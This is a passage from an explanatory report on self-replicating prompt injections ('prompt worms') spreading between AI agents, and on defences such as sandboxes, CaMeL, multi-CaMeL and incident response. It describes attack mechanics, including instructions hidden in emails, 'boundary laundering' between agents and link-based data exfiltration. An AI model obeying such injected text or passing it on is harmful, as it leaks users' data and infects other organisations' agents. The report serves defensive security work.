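The sandbox may not prevent every kind of spread, even though the team measured none. It tested spread with an ordinary prompt in a new channel, where the agent could probably draw only on its stored files. An agent might still repeat a message from its current conversation. In the earlier study of three agent frameworks, turning off file writing stopped persistence but not spread. A sandboxed agent that can still post messages may therefore infect others until its session ends. In the tested configuration, the sandbox would also discard changes the owner wanted, such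 as a note that she never takes calls before ten.

### Settings that owners leave off

Few owners appear to use these controls. In April 2026 Zhang and colleagues collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files from 88 public GitHub repositories. Of the 82 files they could read, none had the sandbox on and only three restricted commands. Limits on who could connect to the agent were more common, appearing in 51 files, but they don't stop the worm because it arrives in a conversation the agent has already joined.

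The sample isn't representative. Only 50 of the files were backups or working configurations from people's own installations, and people who publish their settings may be less careful than others. Still, if one owner in ten used the sandbox, a random sample of 50 owners would have only about a 0.5% chance of including no sandbox users.

The team also scanned 393 shared templates that describe an agent's personality. About 45% contained some security advice, mostly about privacy, but almost none contained advice to protect the agent's own instruction files. The paper gives the number that did as "fewer than 5" in one place and zero in another.

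Complaints on GitHub suggest why owners avoid the controls. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals before switching to a less strict setting. According to another report, choosing "Always Allow" for one harmless command gave the agent permission to use the whole command shell. The team recommends that OpenClaw ship with the sandbox on, so that owners would have to choose to turn it off. This would probably protect more people than better documentation, since so few owners change the default.

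### Stopping stored text from coming back

A sandbox that discards every change also discards useful ones. The researchers who found 31 carriers in those three frameworks proposed a more selective defence, RTW-A, which lets an agent save outside text but controls what the agent can do after it rereads that text.

The software around the model labels text from outside as tainted, along with anything the model writes after reading such text. The labels last across sessions, and the model can't remove them. The software then applies a different rule to each kind of material:

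- The agent can't change its instruction files while it is running. They change only through a trusted update from outside.
- The agent can write to ordinary files, but it can't load a tainted file into its context while it is able to send messages, run commands or take other high-risk actions.
- New memories go into a waiting area. The software promotes only those that have a fixed form, an approved source and an expiry date, so a meeting preference might qualify but a rule about future messages would not.
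- The agent can read new emails and web pages, but then loses its high-risk tools until the software resets its context or a person approves the action.

For each ordinary file, the sequence of operations has to fit the pattern

R\* W\*

where R is a read that puts the file into the model's context, W is a write that may contain outside text, and the star means any number of times. All the reads must come before the first such write. AgentWorm's attack on the instruction file breaks this pattern, because the agent writes the text and then loads it at the next start.

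The researchers also prove that no worm can complete the sequence of write, read and high-risk action. The software blocks the read if the worm's text comes back through a file, and blocks the action if the text has just arrived from outside. The proof assumes that the software sees every read and every high-risk action and never loses a label. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the hard part is building software that meets them. For example, an agent with direct access to the disk could bypass the labels.

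In tests on one framework, RTW-A blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated, and they report no disruption to legitimate work. They don't give the number of trials or a success rate for ordinary tasks, and they are withholding their measurements of delay until the developers have had time to respond. RTW-A would probably disrupt an email assistant, because the assistant's main job is to read a stranger's message and then send a reply, which RTW-A blocks unless a person approves it.

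### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL reduces that conflict by deciding what the agent will do before it reads anything from outside. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the parts of the system. Suppose Ben asks his assistant to find the date of the party in Ana's email and tell Chloe:

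1. A planning model reads Ben's request and a description of the available tools, but not his mailbox. It writes a short program that fetches Ana's email, extracts the date and sends the date to Chloe.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
4. The interpreter stores the date with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
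5. Before the email goes out, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

If Ana's email also contains an instruction to forward Ben's whole mailbox, the second model may follow it, but the worst it can do is return a wrong date. The planning model never receives the instruction, and the program has no step that forwards a mailbox.

The labels protect against a different attack. If Ben asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in Ana's email, the assistant can plan the right steps and still send the contract to an attacker, because whoever wrote the email chose the address. A policy can use the labels to block sending a private document to an address that came from an untrusted source.

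Neither protection necessarily stops a worm from copying itself. If Ben asks his assistant to send Chloe a summary of Ana's email, the second model could include Ana's instruction in the summary, and the plan would send it to Chloe. If Chloe's assistant runs CaMeL, it would treat the instruction as data but might still copy it into another summary. An ordinary assistant might follow the instruction. The risk is lower when the second model returns only dates, names or amounts, because these leave little room for an instruction.

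*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes several simpler designs that are also meant to prevent an agent from taking harmful actions because of untrusted text it has read. In the strictest design, the model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. This is much easier to build than CaMeL, but it is better suited to a customer service menu than to an assistant that has to read email.

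Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan, which is a program, into a map of possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as sending a message to a recipient chosen by an untrusted source. If CaMeLoT finds one, the planning model can revise the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

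### CaMeL's results

In outside tests, CaMeL blocked almost all attacks but failed many ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks for several models and measured how many succeeded and how many tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
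| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL let through 2.5% of newly written attacks, compared with 17.5% with no defence, and scored 27.5% for usefulness. PromptArmor, a filter, let through 7.5% of the attacks and scored 90% for usefulness. All these percentages are consistent with a test of about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor.

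Some of the low scores come from papers that promote a rival defence, and CaMeL needs careful preparation. The planning model writes its program before it receives any results, so it needs a description of each tool's output format, which standard benchmarks often don't provide. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, added the missing descriptions and tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss may therefore shrink further as models improve at planning.

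Most of the remaining failures came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes only a tool's output shows that another step is needed, and CaMeL can't add a step that isn't already in the program. In other cases, a tool returned data for a slightly different machine or period, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Peters-Gill and colleagues, 2026). For example, a program might set a variable to "urgent" if an email contains a certain phrase. The word "urgent" comes from the trusted program, but the email's content determines whether the variable gets that value. The interpreter can miss this kind of influence and leave the variable marked as trusted.

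Other designs reportedly lose less usefulness. *Kairos* (2026) presents a system that, in its designers' own tests, completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks with one model, compared with 87.0% for the undefended agent. In their tests on more open-ended tasks with GPT-4o, it cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed during attacks also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%.

### When one agent instructs another

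CaMeL protects a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents give one another instructions. They set up three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2. One searched a database, one sent notifications and one coordinated the other two. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the same information to an outsider.

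The database agent and the coordinator both treated the instruction as data and didn't change their plans. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats the coordinator's requests as coming from its user, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. A prompt worm depends on untrusted text becoming trusted in this way at every hop.

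They also prove that in any system of two or more agents, if a tool returns untrusted text and the agents can use earlier results in later requests, at least one possible user request will let that text change an agent's plan. The agent that reads the text either passes it to an agent below it or returns it to the agent above, which uses it in a later instruction.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into an instruction and a separate set of variables. The interpreter prevents the instruction from depending on any tool's output. Anything taken from a tool goes into the variables, which keep their labels. The receiving agent's program can use the variables, but its planning model can't read them.

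The team tested both versions on five models, with 949 attack cases per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate version used boundary laundering. The extra protection reduced usefulness on the maintenance tasks by 3.2 percentage points, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

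The attacks were fairly weak, however. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without added defenses, and nearly all the improvement was in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team also turned off CaMeL's security policies, which would probably have blocked some legitimate actions as well as attacks.

Multi-CaMeL works only for agents arranged as a tree, where each takes requests from one agent above it. Group chats and shared files, where AgentWorm and the simulated file-sharing worm spread, don't have that structure. Email is easier in one respect, because an assistant running CaMeL can treat every incoming message as data, whoever sent it. Agents in a group chat are often supposed to act on one another's requests, so the software needs another way to decide which to trust.

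### Ben's assistant before and after

Suppose Ben's assistant files every email, searches all of them when it writes, and sends replies by itself. Ana's party message can then pass through all five links. Ben's company then rebuilds the assistant along the lines of CaMeL, and Ben gives it a standing request to answer colleagues' questions about dates. Nobody has tested this exact combination, but it should have roughly the following effects.

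| Link | With the controls | What Ben loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reads outside text | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Keeps the text | The mailbox keeps it, but memory and instruction files don't | Free-form notes learned from emails |
| Follows the instruction | The model that reads emails may obey, but has no tools | Requests such as "do whatever Ana asks" |
| Copies the instruction | Automatic replies contain only dates | Automatic summaries and quotations |
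| Reaches another application | Ben must approve any message that includes other outside text | Unattended replies to most questions |

When Chloe asks about the party, the assistant finds Ana's email, extracts "Friday" and sends only that. The reply can't carry Ana's instruction, so the chain breaks at the fourth link. If Chloe instead asks what Ana wrote about the party, the answer needs free text and may include the instruction. Ben then has to notice the instruction before he approves the message.

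In the company where R was 4, suppose 15 of each infected assistant's 20 messages to colleagues needed only a date. At the same 20% success rate, the other five would reduce R to 5 × 0.2 = 1. The outbreak would then shrink only if Ben and his colleagues rejected some of the infected drafts.

### Whether people read what they approve

People are bad at this kind of check. Willison reports a study by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, Claude Code. In each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of testers refused it. If people caught infected emails at the same rate, approval alone would lower R in the original company from 4 to about 3.5. If the other controls had already lowered R to 1, approval would lower it further, to about 0.86.

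The testers were approving commands, and they might check emails sent in their own names more carefully. But an infected draft could also be harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command, especially if the instruction is in white text. The objection that approval prompts tire people therefore applies to assistants that ask every time. An assistant that asks about five messages instead of 20 is more likely to get Ben's attention, and it could highlight the words that came from outside so that he doesn't have to reread the whole draft.

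Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions before they run. It would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. In August 2026, however, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that used a misleading file rather than injected instructions, and he said it worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Automatic review is better than asking a tired person to approve actions, but the reviewing model can misjudge the danger, as in any defence that relies on a model's judgement.

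Fixed software limits are more predictable, though their designers can leave gaps. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that came from the user or a search, plus links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for every letter and got Claude to spell out a user's name by following the links. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened. A fixed rule can close such a gap completely once a designer finds it, whereas more training usually only makes an attack less likely to work.

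### How much usefulness to give up

Strict separation makes agents less useful because it limits their ability to choose the next step based on what they read. An agent without this restriction can sort out a cancelled flight by reading the airline's email and working out what to do, even if the user doesn't know what the email says. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) proposes a way to recover some of this flexibility for agents that operate a computer screen. The planning model writes a program with branches for what might appear on the screen, and a second model reads the screen to choose a branch. An attacker could still make the program take the wrong branch, but couldn't add a new one.

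Most jobs don't need that much freedom. An agent that confirms delivery dates can work from a fixed plan, and one that researches suppliers on the web can do without an email account. Companies can therefore reserve the riskiest combination, reading and sending freely, for the few tasks that need it, and have a person watch those closely. Splitting work between a research agent and an email agent fails if the research agent's report becomes part of the email agent's instructions, so the email agent has to receive the report only as data.

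## Responding to an outbreak across many organisations

A company can make its own agents treat outside text as data, but it can't do the same for its customers' and suppliers' agents, and it has limited reason to pay for their protection. In the company where everyone has the same assistant, each infected assistant sends 10 messages to outsiders. If one outsider in ten has a vulnerable assistant and 20% of the messages to those assistants pass the infection on, 500 infected employees cause about 100 infections elsewhere. The company pays to clean up its own 500 infections, but other organisations pay for the other 100 and any outbreaks that follow, which economists call an externality. Companies will probably spend too little on filtering the email they send to outsiders, because those filters mostly protect the outsiders rather than the company that buys them.

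No single party can see the whole chain. Ben's company can see Ana's email arrive and his assistant's reply leave, but not what Chloe's assistant does with the reply. A model provider may process the text for all three people without knowing that one assistant's output became another's input. The email provider can see the messages, but not which stored email the model read before writing them.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that an organisation can vet its own agents rigorously and still be compromised through services it shares with others. In their hypothetical example, an attacker takes over a server that provides a popular tool. Within hours, agents at dozens of organisations that have no business relationship with one another are following the same instructions.

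### Stopping the spread

No organisation appears to have publicly described responding to a prompt worm, so the response steps have to be adapted from ordinary incident response, based on how the test worms behaved.

| Step | Records needed | Where ordinary malware practice falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the worm | What each model read and wrote, with the account and time | There is no malicious file to identify |
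| Stop outgoing messages | Which applications can send, their scheduled tasks and queued messages | Disconnecting a laptop doesn't stop an assistant that runs in the cloud |
| Find the copies | What each application stored, when and from which source | Virus scanners don't look for instructions in an assistant's memory |
| Clean up | Dated versions of memories, instruction files and add-ons | There is no patch, and backups may contain the text |
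| Notify recipients | Everyone who received an infected message or file | A warning that quotes the text can spread it |

Security teams usually identify malware by its hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing one character changes the hash, so the hash of one Morris II draft wouldn't match the next, which had a different opening and different stolen details. Responders can instead hash every run of eight consecutive words and look for runs that appear in many accounts. Suppose two 300-word emails share only a 60-word instruction. Each email contains 293 such runs, and 53 of them match. A comparison of the whole emails would rate them only about 10% alike, but 53 identical runs in unrelated emails would stand out.

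Responders can distinguish a worm's text from email signatures and legal disclaimers, which also appear in many accounts, because each assistant receives the worm's text before first writing it, and the number of accounts containing it keeps growing. To see this, they need records of what the model read, which ordinary email logs don't contain. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC's David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. He adds that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. These logs will contain the worm's text, so nobody should ask an ordinary AI assistant to summarise them.

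Responders should stop outgoing messages before they start cleaning, because every new copy adds to the cleanup. If each infected assistant sends 20 internal messages over ten days and 20% of them succeed, it infects an average of 0.4 colleagues a day. Responders then have to stop each assistant less than two and a half days after it is infected to keep R, the average number of new infections each one causes, below 1. If an infected agent posts to a vulnerable agent every five minutes, with the same success rate, responders have less than 25 minutes.

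Few security teams can react that fast, so the response has to be automated. Reid and colleagues recommend circuit breakers, which are hard limits on how often an agent can act or use a tool, though they acknowledge that the right limits are difficult to choose.

Responders can turn off an assistant's sending tools and scheduled tasks without cutting off email, which staff can continue to write by hand. In 1988, some sites disconnected from the network to escape the Morris worm and so could not receive the emailed instructions for removing it.

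### Finding and removing the copies

For each infected message, responders can use the record of what the model had in its context to trace where the infection came from, and the list of recipients to see where it may have spread. This can turn up a paraphrased copy that a search for matching words would miss. If the worm spreads as AgentWorm did, responders also have to search for the name of its add-on or the address of its web page, because the messages may contain nothing else.

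The search has to cover mailboxes, archives, shared files, memories, instruction files, installed add-ons and the index that a RAG application searches. That index may keep a copy of an email after the user deletes the original.

Technicians should start by moving infected messages, files and add-ons to a place that no AI application can read. If they clear the memory of Ben's assistant first, the assistant may read the same infected report an hour later and be infected again. Files left in circulation restarted one of the simulated file-sharing outbreaks. Technicians can then clean memories and instruction files and end any open sessions, which may still have the worm's text in their context. After that, they can let a few assistants at a time start sending again and watch for new copies of the worm.

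The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can restore one that worked properly. After a worm infection, operators need a version from before the worm's text arrived, which may be long before the first symptoms. If an infected email arrived in March and first affected a reply in June, a May backup would still contain the worm. Restoring a February backup would remove it, but would also remove everything useful that the assistant has stored since.

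Restoring the assistant doesn't correct documents it has already changed. If Copilot has halved the figures in a report, as in Måløy's demonstration, deleting the hidden instructions leaves the wrong figures in place. The model is also just as likely to follow the same text if it arrives again, so the company has to add a defence before reconnecting the assistant, such as blocking the known wording or making instruction files read-only.

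The company then has to warn everyone who received a copy, including people without an AI assistant, because they may forward it to someone who has one. The warning shouldn't quote the worm, because the recipients' assistants will probably read the warning too. It can give the sender, date, file name and hashes of the eight-word runs, so other companies can search for copies without receiving the text. If the worm collected private details, the company may also have to tell the people whose details it took.

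Companies can warn each other faster if they know whom to contact. In *When AI agents interact*, the Australian government's National AI Centre advises organisations to agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation points before their agents start working together.

### Who can act for many customers at once

The maker of an AI application can best see what happens inside it, because the maker's software selects the stored text and runs the tools. The maker can also turn off a feature or fix a flaw for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

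An add-on marketplace can withdraw a malicious package, but this doesn't remove the copies people have installed. Reid and colleagues recommend that publishers sign their tools cryptographically, so that an agent can check where a tool came from, and that registries quickly send withdrawals to users' software. However, if a marketplace learns of a malicious package late, it may already have sent it to many users with a valid signature.

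Email and chat platforms can detect the same passage moving between accounts, whichever model wrote it. Many already filter spam and can remove messages after delivery. They can't detect the passage where end-to-end encryption hides the text from them, as in WhatsApp.

National cyber agencies don't normally see any of this traffic. They can collect reports from companies that see it, warn the public, and bring competitors together.

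### Blocking the text at the model provider

A model provider can block a known worm for all its customers at once. OpenAI says its automated systems scan for and block prompt injections in real time, and that it updates these systems quickly as new attacks emerge. It doesn't describe how it would trace an infection from one customer to another.

The effect of such a block depends on how many applications use a provider that applies it. Suppose R is 2.4, the providers' block stops 90% of copies, and 30% of vulnerable assistants run on local models, which no provider can see. If the two groups are evenly mixed, R becomes

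2.4 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.89

and the outbreak shrinks. If half the assistants run on local models, R is 1.32 and the worm keeps spreading. An agent that runs on its owner's computer isn't necessarily in the unprotected group, because it may use a company's model, as many OpenClaw agents do.

During an outbreak, the immediate task is to stop the copies already in circulation, and blocking known bad text can help. A block that works for a week is useful if responders spend the week removing the copies. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad text, because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. This is a strong objection to using them as a permanent defence, and a reworded version of Måløy's attack did get past Microsoft's first fix.

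Even rare false alarms are a problem. If a provider handles a billion requests a day and wrongly blocks one in a million, it interrupts a thousand legitimate tasks daily. Some of the people affected will be researchers and security staff studying the worm. Instead of blocking requests, the provider could let the model answer but withhold its sending tools. This would stop most automatic copies and cause less disruption, although a person could still send an infected draft by hand.

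Privacy is harder to protect, because the provider has to inspect customers' confidential correspondence to find a match. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts, so it could compare those prompts with known hashes as they pass through but couldn't search old traffic for the first infection. The case for a block is strongest when the provider looks only for a specific worm, ends the search after a fixed period and tells customers when it has blocked something. General scanning for suspicious instructions is more intrusive and more error-prone.

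### What current guidance asks for

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists prompt self-replication as technique AML.T0061. MITRE also has a catalogue of defences, D3FEND, but in August 2026 its page on the technique, *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, did not link it to any defence. The ATLAS entry has three mitigations, according to PromptRiskDB: guardrails, guidelines that tell the model how to respond, and safety training. All three are meant to stop a single application from copying the prompt, and none covers tracing an infection or warning the next organisation.

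*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), from the non-profit security group OWASP, lists poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures among the main risks. According to the security company Aikido, the recommended measures include recording where memories came from, deleting suspicious ones after a time and signing messages between agents. Signatures help investigators trace messages and stop an attacker from impersonating Ben's assistant, but they don't stop a worm, because Ben's infected assistant is the real sender and will sign the infected message.

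David C's post is mainly advice for developers of single applications. He recommends a rule from a discussion on X: when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should fall to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the tools its owner would give a stranger. This would help contain a worm, but the post doesn't discuss spread between organisations.

The joint guidance from the five countries' agencies comes closest to covering an outbreak across many organisations, but most of its advice concerns systems that one organisation controls, and it doesn't name anyone to lead a response across several. It warns that a compromised agent can pass malicious plans directly to other agents, and that the resulting misbehaviour can be hard to trace and contain. It recommends that organisations keep unified logs of all exchanges between agents, test their procedures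 for responding to a compromised agent, and work with AI developers and governments to collect information about threats.

In the United States, guidance is at an earlier stage. In January, the standards agency NIST (2026), through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), asked the public for ways to measure and improve the security of AI agents. The notice imposes no requirements. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST's wider work on agent standards covers reliable interaction between agents from different vendors. If that work produced a common log format, investigators could match one company's outgoing messages with another's incoming ones.

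### Disclosing a prompt injection

Companies also lack a settled way to report these attacks. The usual system for software flaws is designed for defects in a particular product that its maker will fix, with a public entry listing the safe version. Prompt injection often doesn't fit this pattern. EchoLeak received an entry in the public register, but Måløy's Word attack had none when he published it. Google and OpenClaw's developers have declined to treat some prompt injections as flaws, while OpenAI offers rewards for finding new ways to inject prompts.

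A self-replicating prompt may work on several companies' products, so a researcher who reports it to one provider leaves customers of the others exposed. It would be safer to share the prompt privately with every affected provider and publish only a description, as Måløy did when he withheld his exact instructions.

Providers need a separate procedure for active outbreaks, in which they share hashes within hours and publish the full explanation later. The customary 90 days before publication are reasonable for an attack that exists only in a laboratory, but far too long for a worm in circulation. With R at 2.4 and one generation a week, the twelfth generation would have more than 36,000 new cases if the supply of vulnerable assistants didn't run out.

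### The precedent of 1988

The programmers who analysed the Morris worm relied on informal contacts during the outbreak. Within weeks of it, the US defence research agency DARPA set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centre gave people one place to report incidents and helped experts and software makers coordinate their responses. It didn't need control over anyone's computers, so it is a useful model for AI applications with many owners.

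Several organisations now do parts of this job for AI. In January 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a guide to sharing information about AI incidents, based on two exercises with more than 150 participants. Participation is voluntary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*. The guide's checklist covers how the incident was detected and which AI systems and users it affected, according to Smith (2025), in *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*. A company could use it to report a prompt worm, although the checklist was not written for tracing one across many companies.

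In July 2026, the White House started a larger scheme, Gold Eagle, through which AI companies, banks and utilities coordinate work on security flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It also includes developers of open-source models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Gold Eagle publishes flaws through a platform run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that hosts the CERT centre (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). But it covers software flaws that AI has discovered, so it is more relevant to AI-driven worms than to prompt worms.

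AI-ISAC, a private body with a broader aim, promises round-the-clock tools for sharing information about AI threats and responding to them. The promise comes from a press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), which is weak evidence of what the centre can do in an outbreak.

None of these bodies appears to have taken on the job of collecting suspected copies of a worm from competing providers, matching them and sending hashes and warnings. Adding that job to an existing centre would probably be quicker than founding a new one, but companies would have to be willing to report. AI developers disclosed several of this year's agent breakouts weeks or months late, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 12 November 2026, Trump's AI task force discussed national standards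 for reporting such incidents. The 2015 law that protects American companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire the following month.
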